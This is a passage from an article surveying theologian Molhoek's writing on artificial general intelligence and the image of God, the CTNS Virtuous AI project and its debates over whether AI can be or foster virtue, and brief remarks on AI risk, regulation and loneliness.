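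Molhoek says that under the election model, humans would no longer be the elect if God chose AGI. It isn't obvious why. Moritz notes that God did not reject the other nations by choosing Israel, whose task was to serve them. God had already chosen humanity as a whole, and choosing Israel did not cancel that. God could presumably give AGI a task of its own and leave humans with theirs.

The best argument for displacement is that election is conditional. According to Moritz, the elect risk judgment and exile if they break God's commandments, and Molhoek observes that humans, as stewards, have driven species to extinction. But exile punishes the chosen people without giving their place to anyone else.

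It is also hard to see why God would be more likely to elect AGI if humans were true co-creators, since Molhoek accepts that election does not depend on any quality or function of the group God chooses.

### The image of humanity

Molhoek names novel creation, self-transcendence and moral ambiguity as the three marks of the "image of humanity". Herzfeld had already used a Latin equivalent of that phrase, *imago hominis*, for what a machine has to show in Turing's test.

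Molhoek reasons that humans, who bear the image of a creator, can create new things, and so it "stands to reason" that the beings they create can do the same. But a creative maker can also make things that aren't creative, as people do with teapots and God did with stones.

Molhoek could reply that he is talking only about AGI, which by definition can do what humans can do. This works, but the novelty then comes from the definition rather than the makers, and AGI would have it even if humans were only sub-creators. His examples are more useful than his inference. Google's translation system had developed its own internal language by 2016, and researchers were using AI to design better AI. Peters could still say that both rearranged what people had already made.

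Molhoek uses "self-transcendence" to mean that humans reach beyond themselves, towards each other and out into the universe. He considers this the basis of human freedom and expects AGI to share it. Niebuhr's anthropology also depends on the human ability to step back from oneself, though Molhoek doesn't cite him here.

Moral ambiguity comes from a contrast with Genesis, where everything God makes is good, whereas what humans make is less reliably so. Molhoek follows Ian Barbour in treating technology as an instrument of power that people can use well or badly, as they have used nuclear research for both weapons and electricity. AI might free people from dangerous jobs or take away their livelihoods. He cites the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, who estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

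All of this is about what people do with machines, and a hammer is morally ambiguous in the same way. An AGI in the image of humanity would have to be able to do wrong itself, and Niebuhr's account of anxiety could explain how. If an AGI had real self-transcendence and knew its limits, it might be tempted, as humans are, to deny one or the other. Its moral ambiguity would then come from its own freedom.

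Hefner was also dissatisfied with the idea that robots are neutral tools. In an interview with Peters for Patheos' *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (2023), he called it "banal" to say that people can use robots for good or evil. He preferred Paul Tillich's term "demonic", for something good that turns against itself. He thought an AI system could function in an evil way even if nobody had built it with evil intentions.

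### Dignity and partnership

Molhoek does not choose among the seven models. He says they cannot all carry equal weight, and that each may provide a rule, a reminder or a boundary for how humans and AGI should treat each other. He leaves most of this to later work but ends with two practical conclusions.

Molhoek wants humans to uphold the dignity of AI. People intend to give machines dangerous or unwanted work, which societies have often left to those on their margins or outside them. He had raised this concern in his 2020 chapter on AI and membership in society. He sees the image of God as a reminder to include whoever does this work in society, and to count them when asking whether a society is flourishing.

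He writes "AI" here rather than "AGI", though he has considered only whether AGI might bear the image. The point is easy to accept for a human cleaner or miner, but he gives no reason to extend it to a welding robot. Even for AGI, the choice of model matters a great deal. If dignity depends on reason, a reasoning machine has it and a person with advanced dementia may not. If it depends on election, the person still has it, but humans can't find out whether the machine does by testing its abilities.

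He also concludes that creation is still going on, and that people should consider all of it when choosing which technologies to pursue. They could work towards a world in which AGI is a creative partner and helps all creatures flourish.

Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, would not go that far. He insists that technology is only a tool, however intelligent it becomes, and that humans have to supply its purpose. An AGI of this sort could do much of the work, but humans would decide what the work was for.

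Hefner's view was closer to Molhoek's. He wrote that as robots serve human needs better they become more like us, until humans, themselves co-creators, have created a co-creator of their own. He told Peters that such robots might function as humans without being human, just as a dog trained to fetch a beer from the fridge is still a dog. He found it more workable to ask what a robot can do than what it is, because people can at least set goals for a machine and check whether it meets them. That approach would let people start working with AGI as a partner before theologians agreed on whose image it bears.

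## The Virtuous AI project

In July 2022, a few weeks after Molhoek became director, CTNS began a three-year project on AI and virtue with $445,000 from the John Templeton Foundation. Molhoek ran it as programme director, and Russell, who had just retired, was the principal investigator. The project addressed three questions: how far AI will influence the evolution of human culture, whether AI can help people acquire virtue, and whether an AI could itself be virtuous. Molhoek said in the Graduate Theological Union's announcement (2022) that roughly 50 scholars had agreed to take part, with perspectives from Christianity, Judaism, Confucianism and Buddhism.

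### Conferences and publications

CTNS held three online conferences in the summer of 2023 and named them after Berkeley, Seoul and Rome, whose time zones they followed. According to the conference schedules in CTNS's *Virtuous AI*, authors had to submit their papers two months in advance, so that they could present for ten minutes and spend twenty on discussion. The public could watch for three days, and the participants met privately on the fourth.

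CTNS's *Berkeley Conference Schedule* lists at least 25 sessions, with talks by Peters, Green, Herzfeld and two scholars of Islam. Molhoek spoke on the day about how AI can influence people. CTNS's *Seoul Conference Presenters* lists 13 people, including two specialists in Buddhist philosophy and Chenyang Li, who writes on Confucian thought. The project was supposed to bring AI scientists together with scholars of religion and philosophy. Several of the Berkeley speakers were trained in computer science, but apparently none of the Seoul presenters were.

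In the grant summary published by the John Templeton Foundation, CTNS promised two new GTU courses, audio, video and written materials for the public, and a three-volume publication organised around the three questions. By the time of the conferences, it was referring to a single edited volume. It is unclear whether any of the volumes or courses appeared.

The confirmed publications are more scattered. Several participants published their papers in journals. Molhoek contributed a chapter, "Reflections on the Virtuous AI Project", to *The Promise and Peril of AI and IA*, a collection that Peters edited in 2025. Molhoek's five-page *Introduction* (2025), subtitled "Virtuous Artificial Intelligence", appeared in *Theology and Science*. The title suggests that it opens a group of papers from the project. If so, the journal may have published some of what CTNS had planned for the books.

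The project ended in about June 2025. In *AI and Sin* (Patheos, 2 June 2025), Peters still described Molhoek and his colleagues as working on it. Two weeks later, Peters and Molhoek revised *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (Molhoek and Peters, 2024), a research brief for CTNS, and wrote in it that the project had "just concluded". The brief also contains their shortest answers to the questions about virtue.

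### Will AI steer human culture?

CTNS's *Virtuous AI*, an outline of the three questions, defines culture as information that people pass on socially rather than through their genes, and cultural evolution as the changes humans make to it. Molhoek's own thesis is that humans may not remain the only ones making these changes. Once AI is part of a society's infrastructure, its decisions could also guide the culture. People might still set the values, such as less traffic congestion or pollution, but AI would choose how to put them into practice, and those choices would affect how people live.

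Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce congestion. The system could raise the price of driving at rush hour, which would lead poorer commuters to leave home earlier or take the bus. It could send cars through quiet residential streets, where parents would stop letting their children play outside. Or it could give buses priority at traffic lights until driving became slower than taking the bus. Each plan would reduce congestion, but after twenty years, people living under the three plans would have different habits and probably different ideas about what a street is for.

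Traffic engineers already make choices like these, and few residents vote on them. But an engineer knows without being told that children play in the street, and residents can find out who made the decision and complain. An AI could settle on a plan that nobody at city hall would have considered. Molhoek's thesis requires only that the AI decide something left open by the people who set the goal, not that it have free will or even awareness.

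People can change the timing of a traffic light in an afternoon, but the habits that have formed around it are much harder to change, and people may not notice that a machine's choice led to them. This complicates the obvious argument that humans would remain in charge because they could still overrule the system.

Molhoek may be describing a faster and less visible version of an old process. Markets have long changed how people live without anyone intending the result, so cultural evolution has never depended on human decisions alone. According to AI and Faith's *14 AI&F Experts appear at Virtuous AI Conferences*, Michael Paulus, a librarian who spoke at the Berkeley conference, argued that forms of artificial agency have shaped human cultures for millennia, and gave the library as an example of one that people have managed relatively well.

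Levi Checketts, an ethicist who spoke at the Seoul conference, thinks AI can change a culture without making any decisions. When people call an algorithm intelligent, he argues, they often assume that what it does is right, and then look down on anyone whose thinking differs from the machine's.

### Can AI help people become virtuous?

Peters had answered part of this question before the project began. Some transhumanists hoped that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could speed up sanctification, the Christian term for growing in holiness. Peters replied that virtuous living "requires willful participation and sustained self-discipline over time", and that no genetic or neurological technology can supply these.

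This objection is strong against an implant meant to do the work for somebody, but much weaker against a tool that helps a person practise, because the person still has to do the work.

Molhoek agrees with Peters about the implant because, as he had already argued about gene editing, a greater capacity for moral action is not yet a virtue. In their brief, Molhoek and Peters accept a supporting role for AI, which might help people decide better by supplying relevant facts and alerting them to the consequences of a decision. They also quote the Dominican Anselm Ramelow, who suggests that people could review their own mouse clicks as an examination of conscience.

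Other participants made more detailed proposals. In *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* (Schuurman, 2023), Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, considers apps that remind people to exercise, limit their screen time or pray. He expects such repeated nudges to shape character more than advice does. Boyoung Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which a robot gave people verbal advice intended to keep them honest, and concluded that robots may not be suitable moral advisers. CTNS had cited the same experiment more hopefully, as a reason for robot designers to consider different ethical traditions.

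Nudges can also encourage vices. Schuurman mentions streaming services that start the next episode automatically, and social media feeds that encourage envy by showing the best moments of other people's lives. Even a good nudge is open to Peters's objection if the person never chose it. Someone who installs a prayer app and keeps using it on bad days is participating willingly. But if a phone steers people into better behaviour without their noticing, they may go back to their old habits when they change phones.

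In *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (Xu, 2024), Ximian Xu, a theologian at the University of Edinburgh, discusses the "Socratic" moral adviser devised by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. Other designs would have a machine make moral decisions for people, or recommend actions based on their stated values. The Socratic adviser mainly asks questions, such as whether users realise that two of their claims contradict each other, or whether they are in a fit state to make an important decision. This leaves the thinking to the user, which is roughly what Peters wants.

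Xu wrote that no such adviser existed yet, though a general-purpose chatbot can now act as one if asked. He also noticed that the questions aren't neutral, because the machine can't ask people whether they know that a value is uncommon without relying on its designers' judgment about which values are common.

### Could an AI be virtuous?

The answer depends partly on the kind of virtue. Intellectual virtues, such as wisdom, are excellences of thinking. Moral virtues, such as courage, concern feeling and action, and people acquire them by habit. Infused virtues come from God. The main ones are faith, hope and love, but Aquinas thought God also infuses forms of justice, courage and the other moral virtues.

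CTNS suggests that an AI that reasons like a human could plausibly acquire intellectual virtues but might lack moral ones if it has no emotions, desires or appetites. Whether it could receive infused virtue may depend on how AI relates to the image of God. An AI with faith, hope and love would be a serious problem for Christians who think only humans bear that image.

Acting virtuously is also different from being virtuous. A customer service program that never loses its temper does what a patient person would do. But for Aristotle, a virtuous person must also know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

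Schuurman thinks AI is capable only of the behaviour. His article doesn't mention the project, but it addresses two of the project's three questions, and AI and Faith lists him among the speakers at the Rome conference. He argues that moral responsibility requires control over one's actions and awareness of them. He says AI has no control, because its trained network already determines what it will produce from any given input, and no more awareness than a spreadsheet.

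An AI system can have "virtue-by-proxy", in which virtuous programmers design it to imitate virtuous behaviour. Humble programmers expect to make mistakes, so they build in extensive error checks. A self-driving car can imitate a courteous driver. If developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, the proxy virtues are those of the raters rather than the programmers. Schuurman finds it hard to imagine how software could even approximate courage.

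His point about awareness is better than his point about control. Many philosophers think that earlier causes determine human choices too, and that people are still responsible for those choices. If they are right, a network with predetermined outputs might also have control in the relevant sense. The proxy is also less reliable than the name suggests, because a rude engineer could build a courteous car to avoid lawsuits.

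Xu, who presented a short version of his article at one of the project's conferences, reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on Aquinas. He says an AI can have "delegated virtues", meaning that its designers give it purposes that serve human virtue, but that it can't be virtuous as humans are, for three reasons. It has no rational soul for virtue to belong to. It isn't directed towards God, the final end of virtue in Aquinas. And no human standard can measure infused virtue, whereas the models and algorithms from which engineers build AI are entirely measurable.

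The argument from measurement shows only that programmers can't install faith, hope and love, which parents can't install in a child either. If these virtues come from God, the limits of engineering don't settle whether God would give them to a machine. So Xu's case depends on the soul, because if a machine has nothing that could receive these virtues, the question of whether God would offer them doesn't arise.

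Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, goes further than the other two by assuming, for the sake of argument, that an AI has become conscious and can choose, and asking what its virtues would be like. He thinks such an AI might have virtues that humans would hardly recognise, because its body, needs and experience would be so different. The Templeton grant partly supported this work, and he presented an earlier version at the Rome conference.

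An AI might, for example, attend to the feelings of a huge number of people at once. Dorobantu finds this "unbounded empathy" eerie, since the AI would never have been hurt as they had. It might also have almost infinite patience, though he doubts that this would be quite the same virtue as human patience, which means overcoming an urge to hurry. He finds "temporal consistency" the most familiar candidate. An AI with this virtue would keep its earlier commitments while learning and changing rapidly, even after its new understanding no longer supported them. He notices that believers already attribute most of the virtues on his list to God.

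Aristotle would not fully share Molhoek's doubt about patience. Aristotle ranks the temperate person, who no longer has strong bad desires, above the person who has them and resists. On that view, the lack of a struggle doesn't disqualify an AI that feels no urge to hurry. The better objection is that the AI never had to become patient.

Most participants seem to have been sceptical about present systems. Herzfeld reported general agreement that current AI programs, and language models in particular, cannot be virtuous. Checketts said most scholars found the question misleading for now and thought it better to ask how AI is affecting people's virtues and vices.

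Two speakers at Berkeley were more open to the idea of virtuous AI. Mark Graves, research director of AI and Faith, argued that AI develops together with the society around it, and that one can consider it virtuous in that setting even if virtue needs God's grace to develop fully. Ali-Reza Bhojani, who teaches Islamic ethics, said that whether AI can be virtuous depends on where moral value comes from. Some Muslim thinkers hold that people can recognise good and bad actions by reason alone. On their view, if an action is really an AI's own and is rationally praiseworthy, it is praiseworthy in God's sight too. He pointed out that the Quran already discusses nonhuman creatures such as jinn and angels.

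Molhoek gives his own answer in the brief, where he and Peters write that no machine intelligence can develop virtue through habit or infuse it into a person. They explain that virtue requires a self that wills to be virtuous, and that AI has so far shown neither self-awareness nor intentions of its own. But they also say that if machines did develop selfhood, people would have to ask whether to treat them with dignity. Their reasoning therefore applies better to the machines of 2025 than to all possible machines, and it is compatible with Molhoek's earlier suggestion that an AGI might be able to deliberate morally.

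Habit is probably not the main obstacle, since developers train a model through many repeated attempts until its responses are fairly stable, which is at least a little like practice. In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek accepts that an AI might develop virtue if the word means only a stable and reliable disposition that perfects the agent, but he thinks it highly unlikely on Aquinas's fuller account. Molhoek and Peters also need the fuller account, because their objection is that there is nobody in the machine who wants to be good.

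### AI risk, and AI and Faith

The brief is also the main record of what Molhoek has said about AI risk. He and Peters quote a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, and they name some of its signatories, such as Bill Gates. They also quote an open letter from that year that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. They don't say that they signed either document, so the quotations aren't evidence that Molhoek did.

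They themselves write that regulators need to move as fast as the technology. They describe President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of large AI models to report key information to the government. They don't mention that President Trump revoked it in January 2025, five months before they revised the brief.

Molhoek and Peters are more distinctive on human control, which many people in AI safety regard as a basic safeguard. They point out that it doesn't help if the human is malicious, and as theologians they expect some to be. They advise congregations to ask members who work with AI to inform the others, and they recommend AI and Faith, a Seattle organisation that Microsoft engineers started. They don't propose a particular law.

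Molhoek was advising AI and Faith by the time of the revised brief. The connection probably grew out of the project, since fourteen of the organisation's experts and contributors took part in the 2023 conferences. In its report on the conferences, AI and Faith thanked Molhoek as the organiser but did not count him among its own people.

### Loneliness

In his 2026 response to Green, Molhoek turns to what people want from AI. According to the abstract, he asks whether technology could be an incomplete solution to loneliness in a finite world where nobody has a right to a relationship, so that some form of connection is better than none. He also asks whether people are pursuing AGI because they yearn not to be alone.

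The premise about rights is reasonable. Friends have to choose each other, so some people will go without friends even if nobody has wronged them. Whether a chatbot helps depends on what it replaces. A widower who can't leave the house and has no visitors is probably better off with some conversation than none. A student who talks to a chatbot instead of ringing a friend may end up lonelier.

Molhoek warns in his dissertation that friends can train each other in vices, which suggests another test for chatbots. A chatbot that agrees with everything would do badly on that test, even if it were someone's only company.
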